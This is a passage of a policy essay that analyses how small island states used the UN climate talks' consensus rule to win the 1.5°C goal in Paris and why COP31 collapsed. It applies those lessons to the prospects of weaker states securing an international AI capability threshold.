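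The questioning is probably the easiest part of the climate review to copy. Delegates from small states could read out a claim from a developer's safety report, ask the people who ran the tests to confirm it, and have the answer entered in a UN record. They could also ask how many hours the testers had, whether the safeguards were switched off, and which results the company had left out. IPCC scientists were generally happy to explain their published work, but a developer's staff might need their employer's permission to answer, and only the governments that host the company would be in a strong position to insist on an answer.

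## How the consensus rule helped the islands, and how it has hurt them

A majority and an official review could not by themselves put 1.5°C into a treaty, because UN climate conferences adopt treaties by consensus, not by vote. The president proposes a text, and the conference adopts it if nobody formally objects. Every government therefore had some power to hold up the Paris Agreement, including those with almost nothing else to bargain with, but also Saudi Arabia.

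### Why climate conferences don't vote

Most UN bodies can vote when they have to. The General Assembly does, and the parties to the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals can too, as Mother Jones' *One rule is dooming the UN climate talks* (2025) points out. The UN secretariat drafted similar rules of procedure for the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. Under draft rule 42, governments were to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort.

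*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains how this routine clause failed. Members of the oil producers' cartel OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued that all substantive decisions should require consensus. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them, sometimes by passing notes to delegates during meetings. The lobbying became so open that the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

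AOSIS and Germany had already submitted draft protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries. Sebastian Oberthür and Hermann Ott, two lawyers who wrote about the dispute at the time, concluded that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to be able to block any strong agreement. So the islands have their veto partly because those governments were trying to stop an island proposal.

Besides OPEC, a dispute over finance stood in the way of a voting rule. Developing countries wanted to settle financial questions by vote, but the United States and France, which would have been outvoted, insisted on consensus for those. Governments resolved neither this dispute nor the one with OPEC. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains competing versions of draft rule 42, on voting, in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that governments have not agreed. Governments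 have applied the other draft rules ever since, but not that one. Adopting it would take consensus, so any government that benefits from having no voting rule can block it.

A few matters can still go to a vote:

- Amendments to the convention or the Paris Agreement need a three-quarters majority, once efforts to reach consensus have failed.
- Delegates can elect the conference's officers by vote.
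- A simple majority can overturn a president's ruling on a point of order.
- A two-thirds majority can reopen a proposal that the conference has already adopted or rejected at the same session.

In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea, an AOSIS member, tried to use the exception for amendments. They proposed adding a voting rule to the convention, an amendment that three-quarters of the parties could have adopted without the rest. But each government would then have had to ratify it, so the rule might have applied only to some countries. The proposal never gathered enough support, and governments have not discussed it since 2018.

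The islands would have lost a vote on 1.5°C at Paris. A two-thirds majority of the 195 countries there would have been 130, and the islands had 106 on their side, or 114 by Climate Analytics' count for the middle of the conference. But they could have blocked a treaty that left 1.5°C out, since 66 votes were enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. The 39 members of AOSIS could not have done this alone, so the consensus rule mattered most to them before they built a larger coalition.

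### When an objection counts

The convention does not define consensus. In a guide for the people who chair its meetings, UNFCCC (2025) describes it as general agreement without a vote and without any formal objection. A government can dislike a text, say so and record a reservation without blocking it. If a delegate's statement might amount to an objection, the presiding officer should stop and ask. Once the delegate confirms it, the officer cannot declare consensus, and has roughly three options:

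1. Ask the government to let the text through and have its reservation recorded in the report.
2. Suspend the meeting for more talks.
3. Propose putting the item off to a later session.

The guide has no legal force, and presidents have often treated objections quite differently:

| Conference | Who objected or asked to speak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six or seven countries, including Tuvalu | The conference only "took note" of the Accord |
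| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president overruled it |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president ignored the request to speak |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | The president declared the treaty adopted |
| Antalya, 2026 | Nearly 40 countries | The president declared that there was no consensus |

At Copenhagen, the Danish presidency convened leaders of 26 countries in a closed meeting to work out the Accord. Khor writes in *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord* that many of the governments outside the room considered this undemocratic. Grist counted seven countries, led by Tuvalu, that refused to accept the Accord, while Depledge counts six. The conference then decided to "take note" of it (IISD, 2009). The United States and other supporters still treated the Accord as operational.

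Tuvalu and the other objectors delayed the formal adoption of the 2°C goal by a year. During that year, the promise to consider 1.5°C gained a more prominent place in the text. The objections may have contributed to this, although other governments also had reason to repair what had gone wrong in Copenhagen.

Consensus was in dispute again on the opening day at Cancún. One delegate complained that a minority was holding up progress and asked for voting to be allowed "when all else fails", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 29 November 2010* (2010). Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia defended consensus. By the end of the conference, only Bolivia objected to the final texts, and the Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, declared them adopted anyway. Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that consensus required that no country explicitly object. Espinosa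 answered that it did not mean unanimity and gave no single country a veto, as Third World Network reported.

Solón had the better argument by the standard of the later guide. But most delegates were exhausted and wanted a result after the failure in Copenhagen, and they were not going to give it up over Bolivia's objection.

Superinteressante's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?*, a Brazilian explainer, concludes that an objection usually stops a text only if the objectors have enough political weight. That explains why Bolivia's objection failed and why the talks collapsed in Antalya, where the EU was among the objectors. It doesn't explain why Russia failed in Doha or why a handful of mostly small countries succeeded in Copenhagen. The number of objectors also seems to matter, as does whether other delegates think the president has treated them fairly. A hundred countries could rely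 on their veto in a way that a single small island could not.

### The last days in Paris

In Paris, island and other vulnerable governments called 1.5°C a "red line", and the French presidency believed enough of them to act on it. In Climate Analytics' account, negotiators from several large countries and groups were surprised, even shocked, that 1.5°C had come up at all. According to the account, the French organisers had paid more attention and knew there was no hope of an agreement without a meaningful place for 1.5°C. St Lucia's adviser wrote it and would naturally see the islands' condition as decisive. But the French had watched Denmark lose control of its climate conference six years earlier, so they had good reason to find out which governments might refuse to sign.

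James Fletcher's facilitating role in the second week covered the temperature goal. In *Why 1.5C matters*, Fletcher and his science adviser, Bill Hare, write that some big emitters tried to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration, and that the presidency strongly supported the islands in resisting this. They describe themselves as having been "laser-focussed" on a 1.5°C limit, although a facilitator is supposed to be neutral.

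The UN's draft rules partly allow this. A presiding officer may not speak for a country at the same time, but the UNFCCC's guide advises that nobody needs to step aside merely because the subject concerns their own government. Fletcher could not write 1.5°C into the treaty, since any other government could have objected to that too. But he could hear what each group could accept, and make sure that a compromise without the number did not reach the presidency as the obvious middle ground. His appointment also helped the French, because AOSIS would find it harder to denounce a compromise that one of its own ministers had helped to broker.

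On Wednesday 9 December, the conference president, Laurent Fabius, released a new draft with three options for the temperature goal, as RenewEconomy's *How 1.5 became the most important number at the Paris climate talks* reported at the time:

- a limit of 2°C
- a limit of 2°C, with an aspiration to reach 1.5°C later
- a limit of 1.5°C.

Fabius listed the choice of temperature limit among the three biggest open issues, along with finance and how to divide responsibilities between developed and developing countries. This put the islands' 1.5°C limit at the top of the agenda for the last three days, but it also let ministers trade the limit against the other two issues.

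On 12 December Fabius put the text to the conference for adoption as a whole, so a government could no longer strike out a passage it disliked. Saudi Arabia, which had objected to 1.5°C throughout, could now block it only by blocking the whole treaty, including whatever the oil exporters had gained elsewhere in the text. The islands faced the same choice over passages they disliked. Nicaragua asked to speak, but Fabius declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging the request. He could ignore one country, but he would have had to stop if AOSIS and the LDCs had raised their nameplates together.

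### What a veto is worth

A veto is useful to a weak state only if others believe the state might use it. Islands have trouble convincing others of this, because the failure of a climate treaty would hurt them more than anyone. The following example uses invented payoffs to show when the threat of a veto works. Each side's points measure only how good an outcome is for that side.

| Outcome | Islands | Large emitters |
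|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Treaty with 2°C only | 2 | 10 |
| Treaty that includes 1.5°C | 6 | 8 |

1. The islands announce that they will block a treaty with 2°C only.
2. The emitters put that treaty forward anyway. The islands must now choose between 2 points for accepting it and 0 for blocking it, so they accept. The emitters can work this out in advance, and they ignore the threat.
3. Suppose instead that the islands' leaders have told their voters that 2°C is a death sentence, so that signing such a treaty would cost them 3 points at home. Accepting is now worth 2 − 3 = −1, and blocking is better. The emitters get 8 points if they include 1.5°C and 0 if they refuse, so they include it.
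4. In practice the emitters don't know which of these situations they are in. If they think that the islands will block with probability *p*, refusing is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) to them on average. That falls below 8 once *p* is greater than 0.2.

The emitters should therefore give way even if they think the islands are probably bluffing, because they would lose 10 points if the treaty failed and only 2 by conceding. More generally, giving way is the better choice when the probability of a block is greater than the loss from conceding divided by the value of the deal.

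Circumstances in Paris favoured the islands. The concession they wanted seemed to demand fairly little of other governments, because each would still choose its own emission cuts. A deal was valuable to France, as the host, and to the American and European leaders who had promised one. Denis Lowe had also publicly appealed to his people's right to exist, which made it harder for Barbados to go home and defend a 2°C treaty. Tuvalu had already shown in Copenhagen that it was willing to refuse a text.

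The example is simplified, because a conference president may overrule a lone objector, and large countries can offer aid or threaten to withhold it. Nobody can know whether the islands would have blocked the treaty, since the French never tested them.

### The oil exporters' advantage

Saudi Arabia's threats are believable without any of this. If oil exporters score a strict text at −4 and no text at 0, they will block the strict text even if nobody at home is following the talks. They can also wait while other governments weaken the text for them.

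Saudi delegates used the consensus rule against the scientific review in 2015 and against the IPCC's special report in 2018. Mohamed Nasheed, then president of the Maldives, had already complained in 2011 that two parties would reach an agreement only for a third to object and lower everyone's ambition. Mother Jones quotes him as calling the process "stupid, useless, and endless". Larger developing countries have used the rule as well. In the last minutes of the 2021 Glasgow talks, China, India and South Africa, among others, objected to a "phaseout" of coal, and the wording was changed to "phase down".

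At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the conference president adopted the final text while AOSIS's delegates were out of the room, so the group had no chance to object beforehand. Its chair, Cedric Schuster of Samoa, had said the islands would not sign their own "death certificate" by accepting a text without strong commitments to phase out fossil fuels. The adopted text called for a "transition away from fossil fuels". The Conversation reports that AOSIS's lead negotiator, Anne Rasmussen, expressed confusion about the adoption, and that the group found a "litany of loopholes" in the text.

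An objection counts only at the moment of adoption, so an absent government cannot make one. The quorum rule doesn't protect absent governments either, because the conference can take a decision with two-thirds of the parties present. That is 132 of 198, and 159 would remain even if all 39 AOSIS members were absent. The UNFCCC's guide, written two years after the Dubai conference, describes a practice of checking that all the major negotiating groups are present before a decision. If that was already the practice in Dubai, it failed on the most important decision of the conference.

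Two years later in Belém, the Brazilian president of COP30 adopted a series of weakened texts so quickly that several Latin American and African countries and the EU could object only afterwards, according to Down To Earth's *Are UN climate summits a waste of time?*. A veto is less useful to a small delegation when using it requires being in the right room, awake, and able to object before the president gavels the decision through.

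### The collapse in Antalya

COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, for the first time since Copenhagen. Turkey, which held the presidency, and Australia, which led the negotiations, had drafted the "Antalya Pact", two political decisions meant to sum up the conference. Governments would have used it to reaffirm the 1.5°C goal, acknowledge that warming would pass it, and aim to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035. The draft also promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories.

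It did not mention fossil fuels. An earlier draft had called for phasing them out faster, and the presidency removed this after pushback from countries including Saudi Arabia, India and China, according to Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026). Accounts of who resisted most vary somewhat:

- Olive Oil Times, a trade publication, names Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia as the main opponents.
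- Hindustan Times' *No deal* also names Saudi Arabia and Russia. It reports that India had reservations about fairness between rich and poor countries, but was prepared to accept the final text.
- Presidency officials told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had eventually accepted a reference based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then raised objections about trade.

The officials who gave the third account were anonymous and had reason to shift blame away from their own text. According to Down To Earth's summary, the main complaints in the EU's joint declaration were the missing commitment on fossil fuels, the emphasis on carbon capture and the risk of retreating from earlier promises. The summary does not mention trade. But negotiators don't always publish their real reasons, and both accounts may be partly true.

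Nearly 40 countries objected when the text came up for adoption, according to Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026). Most were the EU's 27 members. The others included Panama, Norway, Canada, the United Kingdom, and the AOSIS members Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, the Marshallese climate envoy, told delegates that her country would not compromise its future "to benefit fossil fuel interests". She also complained that richer partners had come with "empty hands", as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports. The conference president, Murat Kurum, accepted that there was no consensus and did not try to overrule anyone.

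AOSIS did not reject the text as a bloc, but it announced that many of its members could not support it. ABC Color's *Pequeños Estados insulares expresan decepción con la COP31* (2026) lists six things that the group had found missing or too vague:

- the transition away from fossil fuels, with faster cuts in methane
- a clear process for tripling the money for adaptation by 2035
- recognition of the IPCC as the best available science, with a date for its next assessment
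- a guarantee that the extra electricity would come from clean sources
- equal treatment for work on oceans and on mountains
- recognition of the ICJ's opinion on climate duties.

People who wanted the islands to succeed disagreed about the result. Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris talks, called the refusal a "sign of courage" in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. Harjeet Singh, who campaigns for climate compensation, thought no deal was better than one that "locks in failure". Ghana had been willing to accept the text and regretted that others walked away. Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace thought governments had stopped a bad deal, but that leaving without one was still a failure for the communities most at risk.

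Which view is right depends on what the islands could otherwise have had. The Pact would have been a political statement, so its collapse left the Paris Agreement intact, including the 1.5°C goal. Governments at the conference also agreed on 36 separate agenda items. But Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* notes that the draft's plan for adaptation finance now has no collective endorsement. The previous year's promise to triple that money still stands, but governments have not agreed what amount to triple. AOSIS wants to rescue the useful parts of the draft by the end of 2027.

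On balance, refusing the text seems to have been reasonable, because leaving out fossil fuels once would have made it easier to leave them out again. But the objectors got none of the six things on AOSIS's list. Countries can use a veto to keep a sentence out of a text, but they can force one in only if the other side wants the text badly enough. Saudi Arabia could do without the Antalya Pact, and there may have been no version that both the EU and the Arab countries preferred to having no pact.

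James Fletcher was in Antalya too, leading the Caribbean group. He blamed the outcome partly on the lack of a major power with enough standing to bring the sides together, according to *COP31 Collapse Exposes UN Climate Process Crisis as Consensus Fails* on the news aggregator Head Topics. The United States, which had wanted a treaty in 2015, did not attend.

### Would voting be better?

During the conference, Panama asked for a way to make decisions by simple majority. More than 130 countries wanted to restate the transition away from fossil fuels, easily enough for a simple majority and very close to the 132 votes needed for two-thirds of all parties. Unlike in Paris, a last-resort vote might well have given the islands what they wanted.

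The climate researcher Indu Murthy objects that a majority vote cannot make the outvoted countries cut their emissions, and might drive them away. In 2025, for example, more than 60 countries in the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, approved a new emissions target that 16 others opposed. After the Trump administration intervened, governments postponed the vote on formally adopting the rules by a year.

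A voting rule can also help when nobody uses it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, have had one since 1987 but did not use it until 2016. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer quoted by Mother Jones, believes consensus only works when there is "a threat of a vote". A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to negotiate, but Saudi Arabia faces no such threat in the climate talks and can keep refusing.

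### Who could veto an AI threshold

Governments discuss AI in several forums, but none of them gives a small state the kind of veto that Tuvalu had in Copenhagen.

| Forum | Who sits in it | How it decides | Could it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners taking part | It holds discussions, which its co-chairs summarise | No |
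| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments and companies that the host invites | The host negotiates a declaration, and governments choose whether to sign | Only as a promise by those that sign |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states with one vote each | By majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Yes, as a recommendation |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | In principle, for the companies that they host |

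The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. A small state can attend, describe its exposure and propose a threshold, but it cannot hold anything up by objecting, because the Dialogue has no binding text to adopt.

At the AI summits, each government decides whether to sign the declaration, and the others can go ahead without it. When the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, about 60 other governments signed anyway. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims. If Vanuatu had refused, the declaration would only have lost one endorsement, whereas a formal objection from Vanuatu at a climate conference can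 at least force the conference president to decide whether to overrule it.

In the General Assembly, small states can outvote large ones. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, over the objection of the United States. It has also voted for more talks on autonomous weapons, on which negotiations in Geneva had been moving slowly under a consensus rule. The Assembly could adopt a resolution naming a capability that no developer should build. It would not bind OpenAI or the United States, but it might give later negotiators a limit to cite.

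The US–China dialogue has the opposite strengths. The two governments host most of the frontier developers and could limit those companies through their own laws. Washington announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. No other country takes part. Even the Copenhagen Accord was worked out by 26 leaders, and the rest of the world could then refuse it.

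Even if states without frontier developers won a veto somewhere, it might be worth very little. In the climate example, the emitters got 0 points without a treaty. Suppose instead that the countries with frontier AI developers get 10 points from an agreement without a threshold, 8 from one with a threshold, and 10 from no agreement, because their companies can carry on regardless. They then get 10 points by refusing a threshold, whether or not the small states block the agreement. The small states would therefore not get the threshold even if their threat to block were completely believable.

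This may be too pessimistic, since some of those governments might want an agreement for their own reasons. The United States and China each have an interest in limiting what the other builds, and both could suffer from an accident. A host government may also want a successful conference, as France did. In each case the deal becomes worth more than 10, and a small state's signature starts to matter. But the United States and China could still sign a deal between themselves and get most of the benefit without anyone else's consent.

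Some states without frontier developers can withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, which gives them more leverage than withholding a signature. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either government could make it harder to proceed without an agreement. Tuvalu and Lesotho have no such leverage, and it isn't clear that the Netherlands or Taiwan would use it on their behalf.

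If governments negotiate a global treaty on AI, countries that host frontier developers will be in roughly the position of the oil exporters in 1995. They will be fairly content with no treaty, and a consensus rule would let them wait. States that want a strict threshold would therefore do better to ask early for a rule that allows a vote when consensus fails. When governments argued over rule 42 in Berlin, AOSIS and Germany had already proposed binding targets, so the oil exporters knew what they might be outvoted on.

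## What the islands won in the Paris text and what they conceded

The islands got 1.5°C into the treaty's statement of purpose, but this was not the limit they had asked for. In Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, the law professor Maxine Burkett lists their main demands. AOSIS wanted a long-term goal of "well below 1.5 degrees" in a legally binding agreement, a pathway for reaching it, a mechanism to deal with losses from climate change, and reliable finance beyond the $100 billion a year that rich countries had already promised. The island delegations that Fletcher worked with also wanted a review every five years, which they got. On the temperature goal, the texts compare as follows:

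| Text | Upper limit on warming | Place of 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | below 2°C | an assessment by 2015 would consider it |
| Large emitters' plans for Paris | 2°C | none |
| AOSIS's demand for Paris | well below 1.5°C | warming should never reach it |
| Article 2.1(a), 2015 | well below 2°C | governments pursue efforts to limit warming to it |

In 2009 the islands had won only a promise to consider 1.5°C. The Paris text made 1.5°C one of the treaty's purposes and also tightened the 2°C limit. But the islands accepted a ceiling that could be several tenths of a degree higher than they had demanded.

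### What the words require

Article 2 begins by stating that the Agreement "aims to strengthen the global response to the threat of climate change", and it lists the temperature goal as one of three ways to do so. The subject of the sentence is the Agreement, so the article does not tell any particular government to do anything. The three key phrases differ in how much room they leave:

- "Holding" is the firmest. It implies that warming should stay under the ceiling throughout, and not only in 2100.
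- "Well below" has no number attached. One government could claim that 1.9°C qualifies, and another could insist on 1.7°C. At today's rate, the gap between them amounts to about nine years of carbon dioxide emissions.
- "Pursuing efforts" describes conduct. Governments that try and fail have still pursued efforts, and the text sets no date by which they must succeed.

Lawyers and scientists disagree about how the Paris text's 1.5°C and 2°C figures relate. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, reads the text as an agreement to stay well below 2°C, with 1.5°C as a more ambitious target. Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) treats the two as a single goal with 1.5°C as the long-term limit. On that reading, warming may temporarily exceed 1.5°C, provided it always stays well below 2°C.

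The ICJ went further in 2025 when it called 1.5°C the primary goal. Rajamani sees good reasons for giving 1.5°C more weight, but finds the Court's reasoning thin. The conference decisions it relied on reaffirm the whole range, from well below 2°C to 1.5°C, and governments reaffirmed it again in Belém four months after the opinion. She points out that "well below 2°C" is a fallback for governments that are about to miss 1.5°C. Her reading seems closer than the Court's to what governments agreed in 2015, even if the 1.5°C goal has gained force since.

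### Duties for each state and goals for all

The treaty does bind individual states, mostly in matters of procedure. Bodansky (2016) points out that an agreement can be a treaty even though some of its provisions create no legal obligation. Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, sorts the provisions along a spectrum from hard obligations to "non-obligations". For emissions, the treaty runs roughly from firm to soft:

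- Each government must prepare a plan, submit a new one every five years, pursue measures at home to achieve it, and report its emissions.
- Each new plan "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The drafters wrote "will" instead of "shall", which makes this closer to a strong expectation than a command.
- Governments together aim to stop the growth in global emissions as soon as possible, and to meet the temperature goal.

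Suppose a country plans to let its emissions grow by 20%, reports them honestly, and promises 15% growth in its next plan. It has followed the procedure, although others could question whether this is its highest possible ambition. If every country did the same, the world would go far past 2°C. The situation in December 2015 was not far from this, as Climate Analytics expected the first plans to lead to about 3°C of warming.

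Some scholars argue that states nevertheless share a collective obligation to keep warming below 2°C. Zahar (2019), in *Collective Obligation and Individual Ambition in the Paris Agreement*, replies that these scholars have not explained what a collective obligation is in law. The treaty also has no penalty for a shared failure. Article 15 provides for a committee to promote compliance but requires it to be "non-punitive".

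The emitters cared a great deal about keeping it this way. Shortly before the treaty was adopted, American negotiators found "shall" where they expected "should" in a clause about the duties of developed countries. "Shall" would have made the duty binding, which might have required US Senate approval that President Obama was unlikely to get. According to the Wilson Center essay, Secretary of State John Kerry warned, "We cannot do this," and the word was changed back to "should". By then the Americans had accepted the mention of 1.5°C in the same text.

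### How Article 4 relates to the limit

Article 4 sets a rough schedule for the temperature goal. Governments aim to balance greenhouse gas emissions with removals, for instance by growing forests, in the second half of this century. Climate Analytics reported that, according to the science of the time, greenhouse gas emissions had to reach zero between 2060 and 2080 for 1.5°C, and between 2080 and 2100 for 2°C. Because the treaty's period covers both ranges, a government that plans for a balance in 2095 can cite Article 4 while working towards the higher limit. The islands can counter with the hard-fought requirement that emissions fall "in accordance with best available science".

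Many people would have preferred the word "decarbonisation", even if it meant giving up the temperature goal. Oil exporters rejected it, along with nearly every other term that mentioned carbon. Burkett thought that without a requirement to decarbonise, the 1.5°C goal was "almost entirely illusory". The St Lucian adviser who wrote Climate Analytics' account disagreed, arguing that without a temperature goal, many governments would have said there was no basis for any schedule.

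He was probably right about the negotiations, but the schedule is still too weak to meet the limit. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) note in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* that meeting the temperature goal would require removals to exceed emissions for decades, not just balance them.

### The clause on liability

Loss and damage is the UN's term for climate harm that people cannot avoid or adapt to, such as the loss of land to the sea. AOSIS has been the main force behind discussions of it since the group was founded, according to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*. The group first asked for insurance. By 2008 it wanted a mechanism that combined insurance against extreme weather, help with managing risks, and compensation for slow, unavoidable losses.

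*Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) reports that in Paris AOSIS would not accept a treaty without a separate article on loss and damage, while developed countries would not accept one that exposed them to compensation claims. The United States and Australia at first wanted to leave loss and damage out of the treaty or confine it to a weak body that governments had created in Warsaw in 2013.

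Both sides got the terms they had insisted on for loss and damage. Article 8 treats it separately from adaptation, but governments agreed in paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the treaty that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

The islands also lost two things during the drafting. A 5 December draft still mentioned financial support for loss and damage, but Article 8 contains no funding, and the treaty's finance article covers only emissions cuts and adaptation. C2ES's *Issues and Options for Equity Considerations for Loss and Damage Finance* (2025) concludes that any such support is voluntary. Earlier drafts also included a facility to coordinate help for people displaced by climate change. Australia opposed it, and governments settled for a task force.

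Paragraph 51 applies only to Article 8, so it is narrower than some descriptions of it. Burkett thought it unclear whether the islands had given up claims under more general rules, such as the polluter-pays principle. Tuvalu and several other Pacific states declared when they joined the treaty that they had not given up any such rights, and the ICJ's later opinion left reparations possible.

### Was it the price of 1.5°C?

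Two accounts describe a direct trade. The Nation's *In the Final Hours of the Climate Talks* reported from Paris that developing nations were under pressure never to mention "liability and compensation" again, in exchange for the 1.5°C target. The magazine had first written "loss and damage" but corrected it. Benveniste and colleagues state in a footnote that the islands and LDCs renounced any legal claim to compensation in exchange for the target, and also gave up a reference to ending fossil fuel subsidies. The footnote cites no separate source for the exchange, and the newspaper article it does cite appeared on 8 December, four days before the treaty was adopted.

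Other accounts describe a different bargain. In Burkett's version, the islands accepted the exclusion of liability to get Article 8. New Security Beat reports that the United States would not have agreed to the rest of the deal without the exclusion. Vulnerable countries seem to have expected this, since Dialogue Earth's *‘Loss and damage’ issue almost lost in Paris* reported during the talks that they feared another forced compromise on compensation.

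The United States would almost certainly have insisted on paragraph 51 even if the islands had given up the 1.5°C limit, because it was worried about lawsuits. If it had accepted liability, the islands would still have wanted the limit, since money cannot restore a drowned country. But if the islands had rejected paragraph 51, there would probably have been no treaty, and so no 1.5°C limit.

The most direct exchange was therefore between paragraph 51 and Article 8, and 1.5°C was part of the same package. Some negotiators may well have presented 1.5°C as a swap, as The Nation reported, because each item in a package deal looks as if it was traded for all the others.

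### Why the large emitters agreed

The Obama administration had earlier resisted both legal remedies and the 1.5°C limit, according to Burkett. It gave way only on the limit, perhaps because compensation could have meant large bills, while the temperature goal left every government free to choose its own target. But this does not explain the timing well. Governments also chose their own targets under the Copenhagen Accord, so 1.5°C would have required about as little of the emitters in 2009, when they kept it out of the goal.

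The wish for an agreement explains the timing better. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, writes of "unprecedented political will" behind the talks, and leaders who badly want a deal will make concessions to those who might block it. But this doesn't explain why the islands got the 1.5°C figure and not compensation or a facility for displaced people. Part of the reason must be that the figure was easier for other states to concede.

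Benjamin and Thomas credit the scientific review, which implies that persuasion was the main cause. Persuasion can explain some of the wording, since the scientists' report had recommended keeping warming "well below" 2°C, but it is a much weaker explanation for the largest emitters' behavior. The report came out in the spring of 2015, yet Climate Analytics describes negotiators from big countries as surprised in December that anyone was asking for 1.5°C. The United States was still resisting the target in the last days of the talks, by Sethi's account, and no new evidence appeared in that time.

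The United States and Europe also had something to gain from siding with the islands. Their ministers could stand next to Tony de Brum while India and China had to explain their objections to stricter reviews. This fits the order of events, because the United States joined the High Ambition Coalition before it accepted 1.5°C. India and China gained no such advantage but also accepted the goal, perhaps because they thought it wasn't worth blocking a treaty over a goal that gave them no specific duties.

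The islands therefore seem to have been able to win the 1.5°C limit only if it placed little burden on the countries that had to accept it. The other explanations mostly help to show which countries changed position and when. If so, states that want an AI threshold need to know how much of a burden it would place on the governments and companies that have to accept it.

### From a statement of danger to a stopped training run

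Almost any government can sign a statement that AI must never cause a catastrophe. But when a threshold stops a named company's training run, the company immediately loses its investment, and its host country may lose its lead over rivals. Blame is also easier to assign than with the 1.5°C limit, because no single country breaches that limit, while an inspector who found an illegal training run would know which company was responsible.

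The Bletchley declaration of 2023, in which governments only acknowledged the danger, is at the cheap end. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is slightly more demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Others at the meeting, including Microsoft's chief executive, did not sign. In one page, the companies commit themselves to four layers of control:

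1. They monitor what their models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

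Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set up a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. The accord also names no level of ability at which a company must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

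The accord resembles the Paris Agreement's national plans without the temperature goal. Each company decides what counts as adequate control, and outsiders have no agreed limit to judge the result by. The accord does add outside audits, but a small state would learn little from them unless the companies published the findings.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would impose a heavier burden. Above a certain amount of training compute, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, with authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A company that expected to pass could support this fairly calmly, since only an order to pause would burden it heavily, although host governments would surely consider that possibility before they signed.

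Some of the other treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review would reserve the most powerful models for a single international institution. Bilge sets the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil set it at 10^24. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve models once the risk is no longer "tolerable". By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is 20 times Miotti and Wasil's limit and 200 times Bilge's, so frontier developers would have to hand over the core of their business. Bilge would also ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

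Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how governments might later relax a cap on training compute under a hypothetical treaty signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising the cap. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

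Even this treaty would depend mainly on reputation, because Finke assumes the signatories cannot shut down each other's computers. The Paris Agreement also relies on reputation, but a government would have much more to gain from breaking the cap. States without frontier developers would have little say in the cap. Finke expects the signatories to press other countries to join, so these states would mostly be endorsing a limit others had chosen.

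### Can governments tighten a weak line later?

Judging by Paris, a general declaration is the outcome that states without frontier AI developers are most likely to win, such as one saying that nobody should build a model able to shut down a country's essential services. There is little evidence that such a declaration would constrain anyone. Benveniste and colleagues searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding. They found such goals in 80 treaties covering eight issues. The goals could have changed policy in only two cases, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, and even there they mainly encouraged governments that already wanted to act.

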